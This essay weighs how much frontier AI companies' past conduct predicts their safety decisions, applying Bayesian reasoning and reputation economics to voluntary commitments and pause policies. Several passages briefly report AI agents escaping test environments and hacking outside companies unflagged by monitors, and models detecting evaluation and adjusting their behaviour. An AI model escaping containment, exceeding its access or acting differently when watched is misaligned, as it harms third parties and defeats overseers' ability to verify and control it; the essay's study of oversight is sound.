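# How Much an Organization's Past Conduct Should Predict Its Behaviour in High-Stakes AI Development

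## What is being predicted, and for whom

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies themselves make most of the decisions that the safety of their models depends on, including what to test for, which safeguards to run, and when to hold a model back. Some laws now apply to these decisions, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compared six arrangements for governing AI, described the companies' own voluntary commitments as the "actually operative governance mechanism" for the most capable systems. Anyone with a stake in these decisions therefore has to forecast them, and the hard part is predicting whether a company will act safely at some later time when doing so requires a large sacrifice.

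Most people begin with the company's track record, which is what it has observably done rather than what it has said it will do. A regulator looks at the record before accepting a company's own test results, and a customer looks at it before building a business on a model that the developer might have to withdraw. Engineers look at it before taking a job. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of the company's recruits joined because they knew it for some responsible practice.

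Investors are in an odder position, because a company's readiness to give up money for safety is partly a cost to them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges it to balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI. Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), noted that this could lead some investors to discount the stock. When Anthropic published its S-1, the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A few weeks later, Amodei told general readers that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The filing and Amodei's statement may both be accurate, but a company has reason to stress different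 things to different audiences, so it helps to consider its conduct separately from its descriptions of that conduct.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises, which the White House published as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test their systems before release, partly with outside experts; share information about risks with one another and with governments; protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model; and help outsiders report vulnerabilities. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish what their systems can and cannot do, study risks to society such as bias and loss of privacy, and build AI that helps with large problems such as cancer and climate change. Nine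 more companies signed over the following year.

Nothing on that list obliges a company to withhold a model it wants to sell. Compliance was also hard to check. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the wording was often vague and that nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor what the companies did. They scored the companies' behaviour from public documents, and the average was 53%.

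The promises that sixteen companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) called for each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would name thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company adequately reduces it, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. The company would also check how close its models had come to those thresholds. "In the extreme", the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has since counted 20 signatories.

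The Seoul text still leaves much to the signatories. Companies set the thresholds themselves, with outside input "as appropriate", and may change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly. A company can therefore loosen its framework and arguably remain within its commitment, so outsiders keeping a record can find it hard to tell a revised promise from a broken one. In the government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments and said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

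A safety framework, as the summit used the term, is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. Some frameworks contain a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting among the policies' shared features.

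A pause commitment is the clearest case of a company binding itself in advance to a major sacrifice. It is also the kind of promise with the least past conduct to judge it by, because a company can go years without facing the situation that would trigger it. Vague wording can prevent a record from forming at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' policies, found the commitments too vague for outsiders to use them to predict a company's decisions, or even to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

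### Competence, honesty and willingness to pay

People who ask whether a company is "trustworthy on safety" usually combine several questions. Competence is the ability to find dangers and build safeguards that work. Honesty about risk means telling outsiders what the company knows, including bad news about itself. Willingness to sacrifice means giving up money, speed or position for the sake of safety. A failure in any of them could lead to the same accident, but a good record in one is weak evidence of the others, as events in 2026 showed several times.

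Take competence. OpenAI had built safeguards for its models, and someone judging by that work might have given the company good marks. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said that during this test the safeguards were "intentionally not enabled", as Gioino reported in *We can't trust them completely* (2026). There was presumably a reason, since a test of hacking ability measures little if the model refuses to hack. Still, skill at building a safeguard is no guide to whether a company will keep it switched on when it gets in the way. (OpenAI's monitoring also failed to flag what the agents were doing, so the competence had its limits too.)

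An organization can also be honest about risks without being willing to make sacrifices to reduce them. Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Risk disclosures protect a company from later lawsuits, but few sellers warn of anything so severe. Yet under the framework Anthropic adopted in February 2026, when it dropped its pause commitment, the company could publish a report finding the risk unacceptably high and release the model anyway. Williams and Freund point out this possibility and are uneasy about it, but they prefer it to a promise the company would not have kept. Their argument defends Anthropic's honesty but does not address whether the company would make sacrifices for safety.

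The best public example of a company accepting harm to its business for a principle also comes from Anthropic. Early in 2026 it refused terms that would have let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump announced a ban on Anthropic's products across the federal government, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. These were real consequences, and in October the company was still contesting the designation in court. But the refusal is not evidence of competence. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three outside companies during tests, while running without the safety monitoring that it uses on public versions. The refusal also doesn't settle whether Anthropic would hold back its own best model while a rival caught up, which is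 a different kind of sacrifice from turning down a customer's terms.

Which of these qualities matters most depends on who is asking. A regulator who relies on company reports needs honesty above all, while a customer whose data passes through the model can rely largely on competence. The decision to stop depends most on a willingness to accept losses, which leaves the least evidence.

### Why the decisive moments are hard to foresee

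The most important decisions in AI development, those where a frontier developer must give up a lot for safety, are rare and differ from one another. This makes them harder to predict than defaults on car loans, which a bank can forecast because it has seen a great many loans. OpenAI paused training twice within three months in 2026, both times after agents had escaped their test environments. Those pauses are some evidence about whether it would pause after another visible failure, but much weaker evidence about whether it would pause before any failure, when it had nothing yet to show the public or investors.

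Outsiders also cannot see much of the relevant conduct. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the companies have not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Based on the year's incidents, he thought the evaluations companies publish before a release might not represent how they use the model. If he is right, the public record is a biased sample of companies' conduct, drawn mostly from occasions when they knew outsiders would look.

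The prediction also lacks a precedent. The summer's break-ins did little economic damage, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could, within six to twelve months, take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Whether or not that timing is right, the question is how a company will handle systems that it has never handled before. The company is also changing. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research, and that it could lose visibility into its own operations as a result. It added that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline. Its past record comes from human engineers supervising weaker models, so it only partly reflects the organization that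 will make the next decision.

The last difficulty is that some mistakes may be irreversible. Ordinarily a firm that cuts corners loses customers, and the fear of losing them keeps it careful. This deterrent works only if customers can punish the firm afterwards and the punishment can still affect it. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole insurance industry, may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Harm on that scale would exceed anything the responsible company could pay, and in the most extreme cases no one would survive to punish it. A record free of catastrophe is also weak evidence that a developer is careful, because careless developers have the same record until the first catastrophe happens.

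### Record, incentives or verification

Amodei's November essay gives an insider's case for judging AI developers by their record. He argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on what its builders choose to do, so it matters who they are and how they have chosen before. He concedes many mistakes but maintains that "our track record validates the overall strategy". The sacrifices he describes are the persuasive part of his case, since a company that cared only for revenue would have had little reason to make them. But Amodei is defending his own company, and outsiders can see only some of what he describes. The quarrel with the Pentagon is public, but it is much harder to confirm that a company quietly gave up a commercial lead, and harder still to estimate what that lead was worth.

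Others would base the prediction on what a company stands to gain rather than on its character. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but expects this to make little difference because Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat" to commercial ambition. Karpf argues that Amodei is not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public, and he expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Anthropic's filing gives this view some support. On Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the company's business plan is to use AI to speed up the building of better AI, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

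Arguments from incentives can explain too much. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) quotes the investor Gavin Baker, who thought Amodei was surely sincere in asking for regulation but also that it would be good for Amodei's business. White House adviser David Sacks has called such requests an attempt at regulatory capture, meaning bending the rules to suit the firms they govern. Self-interest can therefore explain both resisting regulation and asking for it. Similarly, one can always say that the Pentagon refusal won Anthropic goodwill among recruits and customers, but an account that finds a hidden benefit in every sacrifice no longer predicts anything.

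A third camp prefers independent verification to prediction. People the company does not control would check its claims, with enough access to discover if they are false. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models", Chan said. Amodei proposed such verification in his September essay, two months before he appealed to the record. Under his proposal, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they could confirm that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for others. In the same month, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't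 solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

Verification is attractive because a good verifier makes the company's character matter less, by catching dishonest companies and letting honest ones prove their honesty. Karpf doubts that the verifiers would stay independent. He argues that bank supervisors sit inside banks because the government puts them there, whereas evaluators who depend on a developer for their desks and perhaps their salaries would come to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. Rost has a worry that would remain even if the verifiers were independent. Overseers need to be able to evaluate what they oversee, but recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. Full access to the weights and training logs does not remove this difficulty.

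## How much a clean record should change a forecast

Amodei and Karpf look at the same company and disagree, in part, about how far its good conduct should move someone who began undecided. Probability theory offers a way to work this out. Ask how likely the conduct would be if the company were committed to safety, then how likely it would be if the company were not, and divide the first number by the second. The result is the likelihood ratio. If it comes to one, the conduct was equally likely either way, and an observer should learn nothing from it, however admirable it was. Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a forecast:

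$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Odds of 1 to 1 are a probability of 50%, and odds of 4 to 1 are 80%.

How strongly a clean record counts as evidence of commitment depends heavily on what "not committed" means. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, a guide for political scientists who study single cases, insist on a concrete rival hypothesis. In their example, detectives find suspect A's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger to A, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it. For an AI company, the useful rival hypothesis is a firm that keeps to its standards until doing so requires a large sacrifice, because a reckless firm would probably give itself away early. The example below therefore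 compares two types of firm, one that keeps to its standards under pressure and one that gives way, where a type is a lasting character that outsiders cannot see directly.

### Cheap promises and costly tests

Suppose an observer starts at 50% that a company would keep its commitments under pressure. The company then keeps five easy promises, such as publishing a model's test results on time. A company that would keep its commitments under pressure has a 95% chance of keeping each easy promise. A company that wouldn't has a 90% chance, since it has little reason to break an easy promise. Each kept promise therefore multiplies the odds that the company is the first kind by 95/90, or about 1.06. Five of them multiply the odds by about 1.31, which raises the forecast from 50% to only about 57%.

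Even that overstates the evidence, because it treats the five promises as independent. Bennett (2014) points out in *Process Tracing with Bayes* that if one piece of evidence wholly determines another, the second adds nothing. If the same compliance team publishes five reports by the same routine, they are closer to one observation than to five.

Now suppose the company passes one hard test, in which it keeps to a standard by giving up something it values, when a less committed company would probably have given way. Say 80% of companies that will hold to their standards would pass, and 20% of the others. Passing is then four times as likely for a company that will hold, so the forecast that this one will hold rises from 50% to 80%. It would take about 26 easily kept promises to raise the forecast as much.

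An expensive test of a company's conduct is informative only if trustworthy and untrustworthy companies differ in their willingness to bear the expense. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, modelled mistrust between states and found that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Both types of AI company might pay for an expensive safety laboratory if it helped them recruit, and in that case an observer would learn little from the laboratory about which type had built it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counts a public commitment to test AI models as a costly signal because the company will face consequences if it backs down. But an observer who has seen only the commitment doesn't yet know whether the company will keep it when breaking it would be advantageous.

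People can agree on every fact about a hard test and still disagree about whether only 20% of uncommitted companies would pass it. An admirer of Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, for example, might think that few uncommitted companies would have risked a federal ban. A sceptic might answer that 60% of them would also have refused, to gain goodwill from recruits and customers or to win trust that they could exploit when more was at stake. With the sceptic's 60%, the ratio drops from 4 to 1.33, and the refusal moves the forecast to 57%, no further than the five easy promises did. Fairfield and Charman see locating such disagreements as a main use of the method. They also warn that such numbers involve "a substantial dose of arbitrariness", which is true of the numbers used here.

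### When a broken promise outweighs kept ones

The same figures show why one breach can undo a long run of good conduct. A company that holds breaks a cheap promise 5% of the time and a company that gives way breaks it 10% of the time, so a breach has a ratio of one half. It lowers the forecast from 50% to 33%, and the company would have to keep about thirteen more cheap promises to repair the damage. Bennett calls evidence of this kind a hoop test: passing does little for a hypothesis, while failing hurts it badly. (A "smoking gun" test is the reverse. In his example, passing one lifts a hypothesis from 40% to 73%, while failing lowers it only to 36%.)

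People do seem to judge organizations this way. *The path dependence of organizational reputation* (Mishina, Block and Mannor, 2012) draws on social psychology to distinguish an organization's reputation for capability from its reputation for character. According to *Bad Rap Against Your Reputation?* (Hardy, 2012), a magazine account of their work, good news counts for more in judgments of capability and bad news counts for more in judgments of character. Block compares capability to a sprinter's record, since one very fast run shows everyone that the sprinter can run that fast. Decent behaviour is less impressive because people expect it. The paper describes how people form impressions, which can be unfair, but the arithmetic supports giving bad conduct more weight when behaving well takes little sacrifice. It does not support this after a test that demanded a large sacrifice. In the example,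 passing such a test raises the forecast by thirty points and failing it lowers the forecast by thirty.

A broken promise may also be weak evidence. Suppose a company has promised to run a particular safety test, and researchers then discover that the test measures nothing useful. Perhaps 90% of companies that would keep their commitments when the stakes are high would drop the test, as would 95% of companies that wouldn't. The ratio of these two rates is close to one, so seeing the company drop the test lowers the estimated chance that it will keep its commitments only from 50% to 49%.

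A company that has simply given way to pressure will also say that circumstances changed, so the explanation alone is weak evidence. It helps to ask whether the change arose outside the company and whether the new promise would be about as hard to keep as the old one. Pressure from competitors is harder to judge, and it is often the central issue in disputes over AI companies' revised commitments. A rival's advance is a real change in circumstances, but some safety promises were meant to withstand exactly that pressure. If a company gives way on one of those promises because a rival has advanced, that should count against it.

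### The company may change before it matters

Mannor's example of a ruined reputation is Benedict Arnold, a hero of the American Revolutionary War who defected to the British. Mannor told Hardy that people later recast Arnold's whole history as treason, although there is a good case that he turned only near the end. If so, the people who trusted him earlier had read his record correctly and still wrongly expected him to stay loyal.

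A forecast has to allow for this. The 80% in the example describes the company as it was when it passed the costly test. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it will change materially before the decision that matters, for instance because it has new owners or a far larger prize in view. After such a change, suppose the old record no longer applies and the observer falls back on a base rate of 50%. Then:

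$$0.7 \times 80\% + 0.3 \times 50\% = 71\%$$

The forecast is sensitive to that last figure. If the conduct of only 20% of companies would hold after a change, the forecast is 62%.

If the company has a 71% chance of being the right type, its chance of passing another test of the same difficulty is about 63%, because in this example companies of the right type fail a fifth of costly tests and some of the others pass. A harder test would lower that chance further. An observer who began at 50% has gained thirteen points from evidence that was very good on these assumptions.

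### What thirty clean decisions rule out

Some observers would rather not guess at types. They may have only a count, say thirty decisions in which a company could have broken its safety rules and did not. If its true failure rate were 10%, a run of thirty clean decisions would have a probability of 0.9 multiplied by itself thirty times, or about 4%. A rate of 10% is therefore just about the highest that fits the record comfortably. In general, one looks for the failure rate *p* at which *n* clean cases in a row would have only a 5% chance:

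$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

In statistics, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* clean cases. The approximation is poor for very short records, and the exact formula shows that five clean decisions are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) used the rule to caution surgeons who were reporting no deaths from keyhole operations. It examined published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a punctured major blood vessel. The true risk of such an outcome could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 120 in 1,000, depending on the series.

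These figures are upper bounds, and using them as forecasts would be a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new X-ray contrast dye that had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. But the old dye harmed only 0.15% of patients, and when the statisticians started from that rate, allowing for the new dye to be several times worse, the upper bound fell to 0.11%. Without such background knowledge, the bound depends heavily on the choice of starting assumptions. With ten clean cases, assumptions that statisticians commonly regard as neutral gave upper bounds from almost zero to 24%. AI companies have made few costly safety decisions, and there is no known rate from a comparable case to start from.

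The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and that the next one will resemble them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines how to assess software when independence cannot be assumed. More failure-free runs may then not build confidence until other evidence has ruled out "pessimistic reasons for not observing any failures". With an AI company, the obvious pessimistic reason is that the thirty decisions were easy. Perhaps the company delayed some releases by a week when no rival was close. The same managers probably made most of the decisions, under the same investors, so the decisions are not independent. The decision people worry about also involves stronger models and a much larger prize than those thirty did. Thirty clean appendix operations are a poor guide to a surgeon's first heart transplant, and the 10% bound would not apply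 to it.

### Choosing what to compare the company with

The 50% starting point was an assumption. An observer can try to improve on it by counting how often similar cases went well, but the result depends on which cases the observer treats as similar. This is the reference-class problem, and it has no general solution.

The company's own record is the closest match to the behaviour being forecast, but it is usually far too short to rule out a high failure rate. Even if OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 both counted as clean passes, they would be compatible with a failure rate of 78%.

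A wider class includes all AI companies. The 53% average that Wang and colleagues found for the White House commitments is close to 50%, but it combines very different firms. Five of the sixteen companies they scored got credit for reporting their safety evaluations, and all five were among the seven original signatories. The base rate for reporting is therefore 31% among all sixteen companies and 71% among the original seven. With those rates as starting points, passing the same demanding test would raise the forecast to 65% or 91%. Both rates may make the companies look more reliable than they are, because reporting an evaluation requires little sacrifice. Companies' conduct can also change together, since Rost notes that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow.

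Another comparison is with firms in any industry that faced a similar prize. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated that 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The share of firms involved in frauds that were later detected peaked around 2000. The economists link this to earlier research which found that companies start more frauds in booms, when monitoring is lower and managers gain more from cheating. AI is in a boom now, which is a reason to expect worse conduct than average. The fraud rate also probably understates how often firms abandon voluntary safety promises, because fraud is illegal and dropping such a promise often isn't.

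For a decision to stop training or withhold a model, cases with a similarly strong temptation seem a better comparison than cases from the same industry. Unfortunately, good counts are hardest to find for those cases. As a practical way around this problem, Fairfield and Charman suggest reporting the likelihood ratio and letting readers supply their own starting probabilities.

### Failures that outsiders never see

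The arithmetic so far assumes that outsiders would know if the company had failed. Lu (2025) examined 1,041 firms that had set targets for cutting their carbon emissions by 2020. Of these, 88 were known to have missed their targets, or about 8%. No outcome could be found for another 320. If all of those had missed too, the failure rate would be 39%. The press covered three of the 88 known failures, so someone who relied on the news would have thought the record was almost clean.

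Dyck and colleagues estimate that in normal times only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. When the auditor Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its former clients had to hire new auditors, and journalists and short sellers began to look at them closely. The economists compared frauds exposed at these firms with frauds exposed elsewhere, counting only those that had begun before the extra scrutiny. Their method assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other firms, which earlier studies give some support, and it counts alleged frauds that companies settled out of court. If anything, the true share exposed is lower, since even the extra scrutiny must have missed some frauds. On these figures, a large company has a 10% chance of committing fraud in a given year, and if none is exposed, the chance that it committed fraud falls only to about 7%.

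The same detection rate would make an apparent pass on the costly test much weaker evidence. Suppose outsiders learn of only a third of failures and otherwise believe the company passed. A company that usually holds firm would then appear clean 93% of the time, and one that usually gives way would appear clean 73% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.27, so a clean record raises the forecast from 50% to 56% instead of 80%.

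Companies have good reason to keep their failures quiet because people weigh them so heavily. According to Hardy, Mishina and colleagues even recommend that a company with a damaged reputation for character discredit the negative information or block its spread. AI companies can often keep failures quiet without lying because, as Rost observes, they define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standards, and interpret the results.

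When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. An AI company's clean record needs the same scrutiny. Forecasters should discount the record only a little where the conduct was public, as with the Pentagon refusal, but heavily where only the company could have reported a failure. They should discount it even more if the company used to publish a result and has stopped, since a company with good news would normally want people to hear it.

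## When reputation gives an organization reason to keep its word

A company that doesn't care about honesty may still keep its promises if the trust it would lose by breaking them is worth more than what it would gain. Around 1980, economists worked out when this happens, mostly with ordinary goods in mind. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would stop a seller from charging for high quality and delivering low quality, assuming that no court would enforce the seller's promises and that managers "place no value on honesty per se".

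A seller stays honest only if it earns a reputation premium, the extra income that comes from being trusted and disappears when trust does. If competition has pushed prices down to cost, a seller loses nothing when its customers leave, so it will cheat even if customers tell one another everything and cheating one of them means losing them all. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money" that customers pay for good performance. They trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workmen because people had to trust them with precious metals.

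### What a company stands to lose

The seller weighs what it can win by breaking trust once against the premiums it would forfeit afterwards. Honesty pays when

$$G \le q \times \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \times R$$

Here *G* is the one-time gain from breaking trust, *R* is the reputation premium the company earns each year, and *q* is the chance that outsiders discover the breach. The discount factor, δ, is what a dollar received next year is worth to the company today. The fraction adds up the discounted value of all future years. At a discount factor of 0.9, a premium of $1 billion a year is worth $0.9 billion today for next year, $0.81 billion for the year after, and so on, for a total of $9 billion.

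If discovery is certain, this company will keep its word when breaking it would earn $5 billion but not when it would earn $50 billion, even though its managers have the same values in both cases.

The deterrent weakens quickly when breaches are hard to detect. With a 50% chance of discovery, the company's expected loss falls to $4.5 billion, less than the $5 billion it would gain from the breach. If outsiders learn of only a third of breaches, as Dyck and colleagues estimated for corporate fraud, the expected loss is $3 billion. In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), Shapiro derived the same relationship for the price premium that customers must pay to keep a seller honest, which doubles when the chance of detection halves. He gave safety features as an example of a quality that customers may fail to detect even after buying a product.

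Late discovery has a similar effect. If the breach comes to light only after ten years, the company keeps its premium until then, and the loss is worth about $3.1 billion today. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, concluded that reputation can work only imperfectly because it rewards good quality after a delay.

A company that may not survive also has less to gain from protecting its reputation. If it has only a 50% chance of surviving each year, the chance that it is still there to collect its premium halves every year, on top of the ordinary discounting. Replacing 0.9 with 0.45 in the formula reduces the premium's value to about $0.8 billion. Even a 90% chance of survival reduces it to $4.3 billion, too little to outweigh the $5 billion gain. AI developers that believe they could fall out of the race, as Anthropic does on Mowshowitz's reading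 of its filing, therefore have reason to value their future premiums well below face value.

Klein and Leffler point out that a growing firm, by contrast, needs a smaller premium to stay honest because it has more future business to lose. If the $1 billion premium grows by 5% a year, it is worth about $17 billion instead of $9 billion. AI companies have been growing much faster than that, so their reputations could deter quite large breaches for as long as they expect to survive and keep growing.

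New sellers have to offer good work at a low price until they have proved themselves, and Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, showed that the premium they charge later repays this investment. But past spending on a reputation doesn't by itself deter a company from breaking its word, because the money is gone however the company behaves. Klein and Leffler argue that heavy spending on a brand is still informative, because a firm would spend so much only if it expected large premiums later. An AI company's expensive safety laboratory might likewise show that the company expects to profit from being trusted.

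### Why a small doubt can be enough

All of this assumes that the business has no known end date. Klein and Leffler note that if everyone knows the last year of trading, reputation fails completely. In that year the seller has no future premiums to lose, so it cheats, and customers who expect this refuse to pay a premium. The seller then has nothing to protect in the year before, so it cheats then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An uncertain end date can prevent this.

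The economist Reinhard Selten illustrated the same problem with a story about a chain store. The chain has a branch in each of several towns, and in one town after another a local rival decides whether to open. If the rival opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. The chain wants every rival to believe it will fight. This threat resembles the promise in a safety commitment because others must guess whether an organization will do something costly that it has said it will do. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market. The last rival therefore opens whatever happened earlier, which makes a price war in the second-last town pointless. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

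Milgrom and Roberts (1982) write in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that if rivals are certain of a chain store's motives, its past conduct is "utterly irrelevant" to forecasting what it will do. Even a chain that had fought every previous rival would be expected to give in to the next one. The economists found this hard to believe, as most people would.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the puzzle by making rivals slightly unsure. In their main example, rivals think there is a 10% chance that the chain is a tough type, which gains from price wars and always fights. Otherwise it is an ordinary type, which would rather share any single market but profits when rivals stay away. A rival loses as much from a price war as it gains from opening unopposed, so it opens only if it thinks a fight is less likely than not. Their formulas give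 the following chances, assuming the chain has fought whenever a rival opened:

| Rivals left, including the present one | Chance that the chain is tough, as rivals see it | Chance that an ordinary chain would fight | Overall chance of a fight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 or more | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 78% | 80% |
| 3 | 10% | 33% | 40% |
| 2, after a fight with the previous rival | 25% | 33% | 50% |
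| 1, after fights with the previous two | 50% | 0% | 50% |

While many towns remain, an ordinary chain acts like a tough one. Backing down once would prove it is ordinary and invite every later rival in, which would cost far more than one price war. Rivals foresee this and stay out, so the chain doesn't have to fight. The fourth-to-last rival also stays out because a fight is still likely, but the third-to-last judges the odds good enough to enter.

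At that point an ordinary chain fights only some of the time. If it always fought, the next rival would learn nothing from a fight, so fighting would not be worth the money it lost. If it never fought, a single fight would convince everyone that the chain was tough, so an ordinary chain would gain by fighting. Because it fights sometimes, a fight raises rivals' estimate of the chance that it is tough from 10% to 25%. In the last town, an ordinary chain always gives in.

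The initial doubt can be much smaller than 10%. Kreps and Wilson found that when more than ten rivals are still to come, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the firm is tough is enough to keep the current rival out. Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result with a different kind of doubt. In their version, an ordinary firm always loses money on a price war, but rivals suspect that it may follow a fixed rule of fighting everyone. They also found that a reputation is worth more, and a firm will pay more to build one, when the firm has more future chances to use it and cares more about the future.

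The result depends on favourable assumptions. A chain that cares little about the future will give in straight away. If an undisturbed town is worth twice what a price war costs, this happens when the chain's discount factor is below one third. With one town a year and ordinary discounting of 0.9, the discount factor falls below one third if the chain's yearly chance of survival is under 37%. Kreps and Wilson also acknowledge that they chose a setting in which one lapse ruins a reputation, and they think reputations are powerful partly because they are fragile. A company whose customers readily forgive lapses has less reason to keep its word.

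Kreps and Wilson themselves raise a deeper objection, that their model's predictions depend heavily on the doubt one assumes. They suspect that an economist could get almost any result by choosing that doubt cleverly. The model explains how an ordinary company could come to behave like a committed one, but an observer still has to find out what people believe about a particular company and how long it expects to benefit from those beliefs.

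### What patience can buy

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a more general result about one long-lived player, such as a firm, facing a series of opponents who each play once and can see all earlier play. They assumed the opponents believe there is some chance, however small, that the firm is a type that always takes the action an ordinary firm would most like to bind itself to. If the firm cares almost as much about the future as about the present, then in any equilibrium it does at least nearly as well as if it could bind itself.

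In *Reputations in Repeated Games*, Mailath and Samuelson (2013) describe a firm that serves a new customer each period. The firm can work carefully or carelessly, and it always earns more in the short run by working carelessly. Each customer chooses between a standard product, which is the safer option, and a custom one, which suits her only if the firm works carefully. Under the payoffs they assume, she orders the custom product only if she thinks the firm is at least 50% likely to work carefully.

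Suppose customers initially see a 1% chance that the firm is a type that always works carefully. A customer who doesn't order the custom product must think careful work is less than 50% likely. If the firm works carefully anyway, the estimated chance that it is the careful type more than doubles. Six such surprises would raise that chance from 1% to above 64%, and customers would then order the custom product. A firm that keeps working carefully can therefore lose custom orders from at most six customers before customers start ordering the custom product. A patient firm can accept that loss in return for the later orders.

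*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit (2024)* observes that when play can end early, a firm may not have time to build a reputation. For example, a firm with a 50% chance of surviving each period has less than a 2% chance of surviving six. The proof also assumes that customers can see the whole record. If they see only the last few periods, there can be equilibria in which even a very patient firm gets no benefit from good conduct.

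Levine and Fudenberg's theorem also concerns what the firm earns, and does not guarantee that the firm always behaves well. A company might earn a great deal from its good name and still break its word when it mattered most to outsiders.

### Good conduct without good character

Mailath and Samuelson distinguish two meanings of reputation. In the first, everyone knows what the firm wants, and it behaves well because it would otherwise lose business. A record of good conduct, however long, gives customers no new reason to expect more of it. In the second, customers are unsure what type of firm they face and learn from what it does. Someone who says a company "has a good reputation" may mean either, but the two can lead to very different forecasts.

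Suppose that any breach by the company with $9 billion of future premiums at stake will be discovered. An observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the company would keep its word whatever the cost, and a 90% chance that it keeps its word only when that is more profitable. The company then resists ten temptations worth $5 billion each. Both types would have resisted all ten, so the likelihood ratio is one and the chance that the company is committed is still 10%. The observer can be almost certain that it will resist another $5 billion temptation, but the chance that it will resist one worth $50 billion is only 10%.

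Keeping a promise is strong evidence of a company's character when breaking it would gain the company more than the damage to its reputation would lose it. A company that gives up $5 billion to avoid losing $9 billion is making a sound investment. If the same company turned down $12 billion, its conduct would be hard to explain by self-interest, and an observer should become much more confident in its character. In practice, outsiders seldom know these amounts, and managers can misjudge them too. A company might turn down $12 billion because it wrongly thought its reputation was worth $20 billion.

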